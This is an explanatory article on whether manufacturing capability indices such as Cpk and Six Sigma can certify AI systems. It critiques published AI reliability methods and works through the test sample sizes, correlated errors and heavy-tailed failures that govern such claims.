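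Baudin prefers yield, which for an AI system could be the share of answers that pass every check. Yield combines pass/fail and measured characteristics in a single number. But it counts a slow answer and a dangerous one as equal failures, and a developer could raise it by fixing common, trivial faults while rare, serious ones got worse. Car manufacturers avoid much of this problem by requiring a separate capability figure for every special characteristic. An AI developer could likewise set separate limits, allowing a much lower failure rate for dangerous advice than for slow replies.

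## What happened when researchers computed a Cpk for AI systems?

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, published in February 2026 by Wallace Albertini and four colleagues at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, is the most direct attempt to calculate a Cpk for AI systems. It adapts the formula and tries it on two systems that companies already had in production, both of which passed. In January 2026, researchers at the AI company Lyzr had instead applied manufacturing's Six Sigma target of 3.4 defects per million, and reported that cheap language models could reach it by voting.

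### How the SCFC approach works

ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for the quality of AI systems, includes functional correctness (roughly, whether the system gives right results) but leaves users to choose their own metrics and thresholds. Albertini and colleagues designed SCFC, a four-step method, to fill that gap.

The company first turns a business need into a specification limit. For example, "the system must not miss many frauds" might become a minimum recall of 95%, meaning the system must catch at least 95% of real frauds. With help from someone who knows the field, the team then collects test cases so that each important subgroup appears in its true proportion.

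The third step estimates how far the test score might be from the true one, using a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample from the test results at random, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original, and calculates the score again. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores forms a confidence interval. The last step is the index. For a metric with a lower limit:

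SCFC index = (mean − LSL) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

The mean is the average of the bootstrap scores. For a metric with an upper limit, the formula is mirrored. If a metric has both limits, the index is the smaller of the two results, as with Cpk.

Albertini and colleagues call a system with a Cpk below 1.0 unacceptable and one above 2.0 excellent. They say a system at 1.0 has "minimum capability", and a company may consider it for non-critical uses with careful monitoring. They have no label for the range between 1.0 and 2.0, where both of their systems scored.

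### The cargo deck and the fraud detector

The first system estimates free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms. One model labels each pixel of a photograph as deck floor or object, and a second converts the floor pixels into square metres. For each test image, an expert worked out a range of acceptable answers by hand. The company required the estimate to fall within that range on at least 70% of images, and it did on 35 of 42. The failures involved shadows, fog on the camera, or containers the same colour as the deck.

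The second system flags fraudulent credit card transactions. Only about one transaction in 12,000 in its test data was fraudulent, so a model that never flagged anything would have been right 99.99% of the time. Missed frauds are costly, so the company set its limit at 98% recall.

| | Cargo deck | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 35 of 42 images right | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds caught |
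| Lower specification limit | 70% | 98% |
| Bootstrap mean | 83.4% | 99.11% |
| Published 95% interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Published SCFC index | 1.12 | 1.98 |
| Equivalent Cpk (calculated from the counts) | 0.32 | 0.79 |

In the cargo example, the paper inverts the fraction, which would give a failing value of 0.89. The definition gives the published figure: (0.834 − 0.70) / (0.834 − 0.7143) = 1.12. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the cargo system, but that monitoring was advisable because the lower end of the interval was so close to the limit. They described the fraud detector as near the excellent category.

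The last row, by contrast, gives an equivalent Cpk far below 1.0 for both systems, because one gets one image in six wrong and the other misses one fraud in 110. Equivalent Cpk is the Cpk of a normally distributed process that fails equally often.

### Evidence about an average

The two indices give different results because Cpk divides by the spread of individual outputs, while SCFC divides by the uncertainty in their average.

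The SCFC index is at least 1.0 exactly when the lower end of the confidence interval is at or above the LSL, because (mean − LSL) is then at least as large as (mean − lower end of the interval). A release gate at 1.0 therefore requires the company's limit to be met by the lower confidence bound, a value that the true average exceeds with a stated confidence. This is a sensible rule, and stricter than comparing the raw score with the limit, but a manager could apply it by reading the interval, without an index. And because the company chooses the limit, an index of 1.0 could correspond to a true success rate of 70% or 99.99%.

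The index also rises with the amount of testing. For a success rate p measured on n tests, the distance from the mean to the lower bound is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

SCFC index ≈ (p − LSL) × √n / (1.96 × √(p(1 − p)))

Quadrupling the number of tests roughly doubles the index. The table applies this approximation to a cargo system whose accuracy stays at five images in six.

| Images tested | Images right | Approximate SCFC index | Equivalent Cpk |
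|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 42 | 35 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| 168 | 140 | 2.37 | 0.32 |
| 4,200 | 3,500 | 11.8 | 0.32 |

The system's rating goes from unacceptable to excellent even though the system has not improved. Similarly, a system that is right 71% of the time against a limit of 70% would be rated excellent after about 32,000 tests. Measuring more shafts makes an ordinary Cpk more precise but does not tend to raise it. If an engineer calculated the index from the 100 output shaft measurements but divided by the uncertainty in the mean diameter, the result would be about 20, compared with a Ppk of 1.32. It would show that the average shaft fits, but the customer needs the individual shafts to fit.

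Albertini and colleagues say the index combines average performance with variability, and they interpret the cargo result as showing a small margin relative to the model's instability. But the width of a pass rate's interval depends only on the rate and the number of tests. The cargo interval is wide because there were only 42 images, and a steadier model with the same score on 42 images would have had the same interval.

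The cargo system's outputs suited a conventional capability study because they were areas in square metres, each with an upper and a lower limit. An engineer could have examined how far each estimate was from its limits, and how much closer the foggy images came to failing than the clear ones. SCFC lost that information by reducing each estimate to right or wrong.

### Recalculating the two results

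Whether the SCFC index reaches 1.0 depends on the lower end of the interval, so the method used to calculate the interval can change the verdict. The bootstrap is a poor choice for 42 pass/fail results because it only resamples the observed results. If all 42 images had been right, every resample would have been perfect too, the interval would have had zero width, and calculating the index would have required dividing by zero.

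*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. Bootstrap intervals and intervals from the usual normal approximation both contained the true score less often than they should have. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and considers the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval valid but wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

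The exact method's lower bound is the lowest true success rate compatible with the result, meaning the rate at which a system would get 35 or more images right only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson method approximates this bound with a normal curve, and the Bayesian method here starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Except for the published row, the figures below are recalculated from the paper's counts.

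| Method for the 95% interval | Lower bound | SCFC index | Verdict at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, as published | 71.4% | 1.12 | Pass |
| Wilson | 69.4% | 0.96 | Fail |
| Bayesian | 69.3% | 0.95 | Fail |
| Exact | 68.6% | 0.91 | Fail |

The lower bound is just under 70% with all three alternatives, so the system Albertini and colleagues cleared for deployment would have been unacceptable on their own scale. A system that was right exactly 70% of the time would get at least 35 of 42 images right in about 3.8% of tests, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval should allow on each side.

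The reversal is narrow. With one more correct image, the system would have passed by every method. It would also pass with 35 correct images if the company asked for a one-sided 95% confidence bound, since the exact lower bound is then about 71%. The test was too small to show whether the cargo system met its limit, so the result doesn't show that the system is bad. The figure of 1.12 makes the answer look more certain than it was.

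The fraud detector has the opposite problem, because its published interval for recall looks too wide. With all 9,033 frauds in the published table, the 95% interval should run from about 98.9% to 99.3%, and the SCFC index comes to about 5.6 instead of the published 1.98. The published interval is about as wide as 1,100 frauds would give. The reason for the difference is unclear, since Albertini and colleagues describe resamples as large as the original test sample. The detector passes comfortably with either value, but an unexplained, nearly threefold difference is a concern for an index meant to standardise release decisions.

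### What four practitioners thought

Albertini and colleagues showed the two results to four people who build AI systems and interviewed them for about 41 minutes each. Two had led the work on the systems and supplied the data, while the other two had no connection with either project. All four agreed, at least partly, that each step was suitable, and all said they would use or recommend the approach. Albertini and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small, that two of its members had an interest in the outcome, and that interviewees tend to agree with researchers who have just presented their own method.

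The bootstrap step was the only one that all four strongly agreed with. One of them called it the standard way to find the distribution of an estimate. That is fair for large samples, but the cargo system passed because of this step.

The research engineer in the group doubted that the index adds much, because the decision is already obvious when a system's average is far from the limit. Albertini and colleagues replied that a system with a good average can still vary enough to be risky, and that a standard number removes an engineer's "feeling" from the decision. The first reply does not work for pass rates, where the average and the number of tests determine the interval. The second is stronger, since a company that releases dozens of models a year may well benefit from making everyone check the lower bound, though it would also need to standardize the interval method and the sample size.

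The same engineer thought that some problems are too abstract for anyone to set a threshold, and that careful sampling cannot fix an unrepresentative dataset. The machine-learning engineer responsible for the cargo system questioned proportional sampling because a team might want extra examples of fraud, which changes quickly, and may also need more cases from minority groups for fairness.

Two interviewees worried that the approach handles only one metric. Albertini and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding, because a team can calculate an index for each metric and pay most attention to the lowest. Their fraud example shows why a team should use more than one index. The detector's index of 1.98 covers only recall, and more than half of its alerts were wrong (10,365 false alarms and 8,951 correct ones). A company that had to phone every flagged customer might also have set a limit on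 false alarms.

### Why Six Sigma means 3.4 defects per million

Six Sigma is a quality programme that Motorola developed in the 1980s. The name refers to a process with six standard deviations between its target and each specification limit, or a Cp of 2.0. The programme's famous figure of 3.4 defects per million is about 1,700 times the rate for such a process when it is normal and centred, and corresponds to a limit only 4.5 standard deviations from the mean:

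1 − Φ(4.5) = 0.0000034

The missing 1.5 standard deviations are an allowance for drift. According to John Ramberg, one of the two statisticians who wrote "Just Say No!", Motorola had been designing to four standard deviations, a Cp of 1.33. Bill Smith, a reliability engineer there, noticed that systems failed far more often than their final tests predicted. Ramberg wrote in Quality Digest that Smith attributed this to growing complexity and to process means that drifted off target, and allowed 1.5 standard deviations for the drift. After a shift of that size, a Six Sigma process has a Cpk of 1.5.

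Ramberg concedes that the 1.5-sigma shift may be a bit large, but thinks it more ridiculous to assume that anyone can keep a mean exactly on target. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, describe the shift as widely accepted. They also found that 19 of 26 textbooks with conversion tables had slightly wrong figures, because the tables left out defects beyond the farther specification limit. The omission makes no practical difference at six sigma.

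### Reaching the target by voting

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 3.4 errors per million for each small step of a business task. The paper describes this as the rate of defects more than six standard deviations from the mean, which overlooks the 1.5-standard-deviation shift assumed in that figure. The target is equivalent to a Cpk of 1.5, well above any value in the tables for the cargo and fraud systems.

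Their system first splits a task into steps simple enough to have one right answer, such as extracting the line items from an invoice. Five copies of an AI agent, running on cheap models from different companies, attempt each step. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the most correct and complete answer from it. Otherwise the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

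Patel and colleagues assume that each agent is wrong 5% of the time and that the agents' errors are independent. The vote fails when most of the agents are wrong, so with five agents the chance of a wrong result is at most:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

The three terms cover the cases where three, four or five agents are wrong. Adding agents quickly reduces the chance of a wrong majority. Patel and colleagues report results for financial documents, customer support and contract analysis. They claim a 14,700-fold improvement over a single cheap model, at 80% lower cost than an expensive one.

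According to an appendix, those defect rates come directly from the binomial formula, the general version of the sum above, so they are not counts of mistakes. But they do not match the formula very well.

| Agents voting | Published errors per million | Errors per million from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | about 1,160 |
| 9 | 80 | about 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | about 1.0 |

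Thirteen is the smallest odd number of agents for which the formula gives a value below 3.4, so the last entry in the published column is the 3.4 target itself.

The formula for 13 agents also assumes that all 13 vote every time, but the system calls extra agents only when the first five disagree. If four or five of the first five agree on a wrong answer, the system accepts it immediately. With independent 5% errors, at least four of five agents are wrong about 30 times per million. On a yes/no question, wrong agents always agree, so these errors alone would be almost nine times the target. Applied literally, the 60% rule would also accept a three-to-two vote, although Patel and colleagues treat such votes as contested.

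The researchers' own data cast doubt on whether the agents err independently. Votes were contested in about 11% of steps. If each agent were independently wrong 5% of the time, two or more of the five would be wrong in only about 2.3% of steps. Some of the extra disagreement may come from correct answers that the software failed to group together. But we would also expect extra disagreement if most steps were easy for every agent and a few were hard for all of them.

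The formula also makes no allowance for drift, which was the reason for Smith's 1.5-sigma shift. If the individual agents' error rate rose from 5% to 10%, because the documents became harder or a supplier changed a model, the predicted error rate for 13 agents would rise from about 1 per million to about 99 per million.

### Whether models fail independently

Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. They report an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 when they varied the randomness setting, and about 0.08 between models from different families. They also derive an upper limit on the error rate of a vote with correlation ρ:

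error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × rate with independent errors + ρ × error rate of one agent

With a correlation of 0.08 and 13 agents, this comes to about 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. Voting would still reduce the error rate at least twelvefold compared with a single agent, but the guarantee is more than a thousand times weaker than the target. Patel and colleagues conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their expression for the maximum gives one minus the correct value. Solving the inequality for 13 agents gives a maximum of about 0.00005.

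Even a correlation of 0.08 looks too low. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) measured the same kind of correlation among 15 models and found averages of 0.46 and 0.38 between models from different families on two sets of questions. *The Six Sigma Agent* used only three models, so a vote of 13 has to include the same model several times. Newer models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

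Patel and colleagues also assume that agents that are wrong will usually give different wrong answers and split the vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the opposite. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

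Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share. They say that voting failed in their tests only when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that no agent had. Contract analysis, one of their three uses, often involves ambiguous or specialist tasks.

Chen reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. If the models' errors were independent, a overlap this large would practically never happen, even if each model were wrong half the time. A vote can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so its error rate can't be lower than the share of questions that every model gets wrong. At 5.2%, no vote among those models could exceed an equivalent Cpk of about 0.54 on such problems, however many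 of the 67 took part.

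## How many tests does it take to trust a pass?

One more correct image would have changed the verdict on the cargo-deck system. An ordinary Cpk has a similar weakness when it is calculated from a sample. The formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole process, but an engineer can only estimate them from the measured parts. Another 32 shafts from the same machine would have a slightly different mean and standard deviation, and therefore a different Cpk.

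### The error in an estimated Cpk

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repeated samples. For a normal process with one specification limit nearer than the other, Jiang and Yang give this approximation, where n is the number of measurements:

Standard error of Cpk = √((1/9 + Cpk²/2) / n)

The 1/9 comes from uncertainty about the mean, and Cpk²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation. At a Cpk of 1.0, the second term is more than four-fifths of the total because the index is more sensitive to errors in the standard deviation. Estimating the standard deviation 10% too high or too low changes the index by about 10%, while an error in the mean of a tenth of a standard deviation changes it by only about 3%.

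With 32 measurements, a common number for an engineering audit, the standard error of an estimated Cpk is about 0.14 when the true value is 1.0. Roughly 95% of samples would give an estimate between 0.73 and 1.27. With a single specification limit, those two values correspond to about 14,000 and 70 defects per million, a 200-fold difference between samples from the same process. Halving the standard error takes four times as many measurements.

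### A process exactly at the threshold

Jiang and Yang prove that a process whose true Cpk equals the threshold passes about half the time, even with larger samples. Larger samples bring the estimates closer to the true value, but about half of them still fall below it.

A process with a true Cpk of exactly 1.0 meets a threshold of 1.0, so approving it is no mistake, and one at 0.99 produces only about 10% more defects. The more serious risk is approving a process well below the threshold, and a larger sample does reduce that risk. With 32 measurements, a process with a true Cpk of 0.9 would pass a threshold of 1.0 roughly one time in four. With 1,000 measurements, it would almost never pass.

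A perfectly centred process is an exception, passing only about 36% of the time in large samples at a true Cpk of 1.0. Its mean is equally far from both limits, so any error in the estimated mean puts the estimate closer to one of them and lowers the index. Most characteristics of AI systems, such as response time, have a single limit, so the pass rate of one half applies to them.

Jiang and Yang also looked at how many real parts are close enough to a threshold for this to matter. They used 880 manufactured dimensions, each measured 32 times, and a threshold of 1.33. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 bootstrap samples from the 32 measurements and counted how often the verdict changed. For at least half of the dimensions, the verdict practically never changed. But for 7.8% of them it changed in more than a fifth of the samples, and for 4.8% in more than three-tenths. Verdicts were stable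 once the index was about 0.5 away from the threshold.

A fixed threshold works well for processes that are clearly good or clearly bad. It is hard to know in advance whether many AI systems would fall in between, but a developer who keeps improving a system until it passes will tend to stop just above the threshold.

### Guard bands and the cost of a mistake

The usual remedy is a guard band, an extra margin on the threshold to allow for sampling error. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, point out that metrologists already do this under the guidance document JCGM 106. The rule for a capability index is:

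Approve if observed Cpk ≥ threshold + k × standard error

The constant k sets how often a process exactly at the threshold would pass, and k = 1.645 makes this about 5%. To pass a threshold of 1.0, a process would then need an observed Cpk of about 1.23 with 32 measurements (1 + 1.645 × 0.138) or about 1.13 with 100. For a threshold of 1.33 and 32 measurements, Jiang and Yang get a required value of 1.62.

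The figure of 1.23 is slightly lenient because it is based on the standard error at the threshold. In small samples the index is skewed, and high estimates fall further from the true value than low ones. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) calculates the standard error from the observed index instead, which raises the requirement to about 1.28. A process with one specification limit and a true Cpk of 1.0 would exceed 1.23 about 9% of the time and 1.28 about 6% of the time. Requiring 1.28 amounts to requiring a lower confidence bound of at least 1.0.

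The same paper derives k from the losses caused by wrong decisions. Let λ be the loss from a wrong approval divided by the loss from a wrong rejection. Approval has the lower expected loss when the probability that the true Cpk is below the threshold is at most 1/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, this limit is one half and there is no margin. The limit falls to 5% when λ is 19 and to about 0.1% when λ is 1,000, which makes k about 3.09. The table shows the observed Cpk needed for a threshold of 1.0, with the standard error calculated both ways.

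| Measurements | 19 to 1, error at the threshold | 19 to 1, error at the observed Cpk | 1,000 to 1, error at the threshold | 1,000 to 1, error at the observed Cpk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 300 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The choice of standard error matters most with few measurements and a high cost ratio. With 32 measurements and a requirement of 1.43, a process exactly at the threshold would pass about 1% of the time, ten times as often as a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 allows. The requirement of 1.67 keeps the pass rate to about 0.1%.

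Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio near 1 for cosmetic features, 5 to 10 for consumer products and at least 20 for safety-critical parts. When they applied a ratio of 20 to the 880 dimensions, 65 of the 396 that had passed the plain 1.33 threshold no longer passed. They report large savings in expected cost (83% for the normally distributed dimensions at 50 to 1), but these were almost guaranteed because they estimate the cost from the same probabilities that determine the rule's decisions.

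The rule also treats every wrong approval as equally bad, whether the true Cpk is 0.99 or 0.3. A guard band rejects some good processes along with bad ones. With 32 measurements and a requirement of 1.28, a process needs a true Cpk of nearly 1.6 to have a 95% chance of passing. A company that wants better odds has to take more measurements, which is easy for an AI system's response times.

### Counting tests without a failure

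Pass/fail results need far larger samples. Suppose a system fails at a rate p and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean tests to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The table shows the calculation for the equivalent Cpk, with a column for a test plan that allows one failure.

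| Equivalent Cpk | Failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.135% | about 2,200 | about 3,500 |
| 4/3 | 0.0032% | about 95,000 | about 150,000 |
| 5/3 | 0.00003% | about 10 million | about 17 million |
| 2.0 | 0.0000001% | about 3 billion | about 5 billion |

A developer has to choose the allowed number of failures before testing. Otherwise, they can respond to a failure by extending the test until the figures look good, and the 95% no longer holds.

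If response times are normally distributed, 100 measurements with an observed Cpk of 1.14 would support a true Cpk of 1.0. Pass/fail testing takes about 22 times as many results because it doesn't record how close each result was to the limit. However, the smaller sample is enough only if the normal curve is accurate far out in the tail.

Most public test sets for AI safety are smaller than the first row requires. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight of them, the largest with 2,100 questions. A perfect score on the largest would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.14%, equivalent to a Cpk of 0.99. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would only show a rate below 0.57%, or a Cpk of 0.84. Kaur argues that such sets are still useful, because 299 prompts without a failure are enough to show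 a harm rate below 1% with the same confidence, and seven of the eight sets are close to that size or larger.

Missed failures raise the number of tests needed further, because the grader counts them as passes. The model grader mentioned earlier approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. With a grader like that, the 2,200 tests would become between 3,600 and 37,000.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows would get through 2,200 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a 2026 paper on testing AI systems, therefore chooses a sample size that limits the risk of both passing a bad system and failing a good one, assuming a true failure rate of half the limit. For an equivalent Cpk of 1.0, a plan that runs about 14,400 tests and allows up to 12 failures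 would keep the 95% confidence and give such a system about an 80% chance of passing.

Kaur also ties the number of tests to how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a system fails either 0.135% of the time or half as often, and the developer initially considers the two rates equally likely. Each clean test moves the odds slightly towards the lower rate. If releasing the worse system would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds have to reach 1,000 to 1, which takes about 10,200 clean tests.

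### Why related tests count for less

All these figures assume independent tests, but AI tests often come in related groups. Several questions may refer to one passage, or a program may generate a hundred arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers in one template. A model that fails one question in a group will probably fail others, so the second question adds less information than the first.

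The standard correction is the design effect. With m questions per family and a correlation ρ between the results within a family:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Effective number of tests = actual number / design effect

If ρ is 0, every question counts in full. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single question however many it contains.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied a related correction to tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 10% larger.

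Scores can be much less reliable when math problems share templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small mathematics model repeated tests of 100 problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from 10 templates. In the 10-template case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Using the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu measured, the formula gives 100 problems from 10 templates as equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

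The effect isn't always large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Qiu also found that earlier results from about ten other systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one, so a developer could allow for it before running the test.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is at the other extreme. It generates about 45 questions from each rule, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9, which gives a design effect of about 40. The whole test had an effective sample size of around 130, and the margin of error on a score of 75% grew from 1.2 points to 7.5. At that design effect, showing an equivalent Cpk of 1.0 would take roughly 89,000 tests without a failure instead of 2,200.

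Asking the same questions again also adds less information than asking new ones. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, unlimited repeats could remove at most two-thirds of the variance in a score, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeated grading can add little information too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

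A release rule that specifies only a number of tests is therefore easy to satisfy. A team could write 22 questions, run each one 100 times and report 2,200 passes. To prevent this, the rule would also have to specify how many separate sources the tests must come from.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft software engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the first failure. A test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

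Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for long testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

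A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without seeing a new fault. This is a serious problem for AI developers, because retraining a model to fix one failure can change its answers to unrelated questions. Strictly, the count of clean tests should return to zero after each retraining.

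Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse.

These arguments apply less strongly to many AI systems than to flight controls. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely have to act but can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. Chatbots can also be tested quickly because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and the main limit on sending 10 million automated requests is money. But Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as a practical ceiling. If we again compare a given failure rate with half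 that rate, 100,000 tests without a failure would not double the odds in favour of the safer system when the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, which is equivalent to a Cpk of about 1.4.

### Getting more from each test

One response is to look for failures where they are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems and found that a few inputs caused most of the errors. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

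One method starts by testing random versions of a problem, notes which names and numbers occur in the failures, and then tests versions containing them more often. To correct for the uneven sampling, it multiplies each failure by the ratio of that version's original probability to its new one, so a failure in a version tested 50 times as often as it would occur at random counts as a fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many model runs as random testing to reach the same precision. On one problem, it could distinguish two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, equivalent to a Cpk of 1.16 and 1.08.

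But the method has to find some failures before it can learn where to look for more. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to study, which are the cases where a developer would most want help. The method also relies on inputs with a known set of adjustable parts, such as school problems, so it wouldn't work for open conversation.

Red-teaming, in which people or software try to provoke a harmful answer, can also be more informative than a fixed list of questions. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list with a harm rate of 0.1%. However, few developers publish how often their campaigns succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and a failed campaign is hard to interpret without that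 figure. A campaign counts as one test even if it involves a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

### Prior evidence, simulation and use

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed, but usually not by much. In the example with odds of 1,000 to 1, if earlier work had already made the lower failure rate nine times as likely as the higher one, the developer would need about 7,000 clean tests instead of 10,200. The saving depends on whether the earlier work deserves that much trust. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers have collected little hard evidence on how well recommended development practices work, even after 20 more years of using them.

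In the same article, they say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often credit them with one. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and the money available. They accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to the simulator and to whatever decides if each result is correct. For an AI system, another AI model often makes that decision.

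Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards therefore tend not to require quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

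Use after release supplies far more data than any test, and fleets such as Waymo's now cover distances on the scale that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. But the data arrive too late to inform the decision to release. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less demanding requirement for some systems when they first enter use. They regard this as a social and political choice about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the tests can prove.

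## What happens to the index when failures have heavy tails?

Measuring a quantity such as response time takes a smaller sample than pass/fail testing only if the normal curve is still accurate for the most extreme results. A distribution has a heavy tail if it falls off much more slowly than the normal curve, so extreme results are far more common. A process with a heavy tail can have a good Cpk and still fail often.

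### The same Cpk with a different curve

The mean and standard deviation alone don't determine how many results fall beyond a limit. A process whose only specification limit is three standard deviations above the mean has a Cpk of 1.0. If its results are spread evenly over a range, none reach the limit, because the range ends 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. With other distributions, up to 10% of results can reach it, which is the maximum under a theorem called Cantelli's inequality. A Cpk of 1.0 is therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to 10%, and a Cpk of 5/3 with any rate up to 3.8%.

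Student's t distribution is a less extreme example. It is symmetrical and bell-shaped like the normal curve, but its tails get heavier as a setting called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With three degrees of freedom, the share of results more than z standard deviations above the mean is:

1/2 − (arctan z + z / (1 + z²)) / π

The table compares this distribution with a normal one that has the same mean, standard deviation and upper limit.

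| Cpk | Failures per million, normal | Failures per million, t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,350 | about 6,900 | about 5 |
| 4/3 | 32 | about 3,100 | about 100 |
| 5/3 | 0.29 | about 1,600 | about 5,600 |
| 2.0 | 0.001 | about 950 | about 960,000 |

When failures have heavy tails, a stricter Cpk threshold is more misleading. Raising Cpk from 1.0 to 5/3 cuts the normal process's failure rate by a factor of about 4,700, but the t process's by a factor of only about 4. The t process would need a Cpk of about 1.77 to fail as rarely as the normal process does at 1.0, and about 30 to match it at 5/3.

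Guard bands don't solve this, because the usual standard error of Cpk also assumes a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed process, a single extreme result can dominate the estimated standard deviation. Most small samples contain no such result, so they underestimate the spread and overstate Cpk.

### When the variance is infinite

A t distribution with two or fewer degrees of freedom has an infinite standard deviation, so the true Cpk is zero wherever the limit is set. But any real sample has a finite standard deviation, so software will still report a positive index. With one degree of freedom, the sample's standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. Collecting 100 times as much data would typically cut the reported index to about a tenth, even though the process and its failure rate had not changed.

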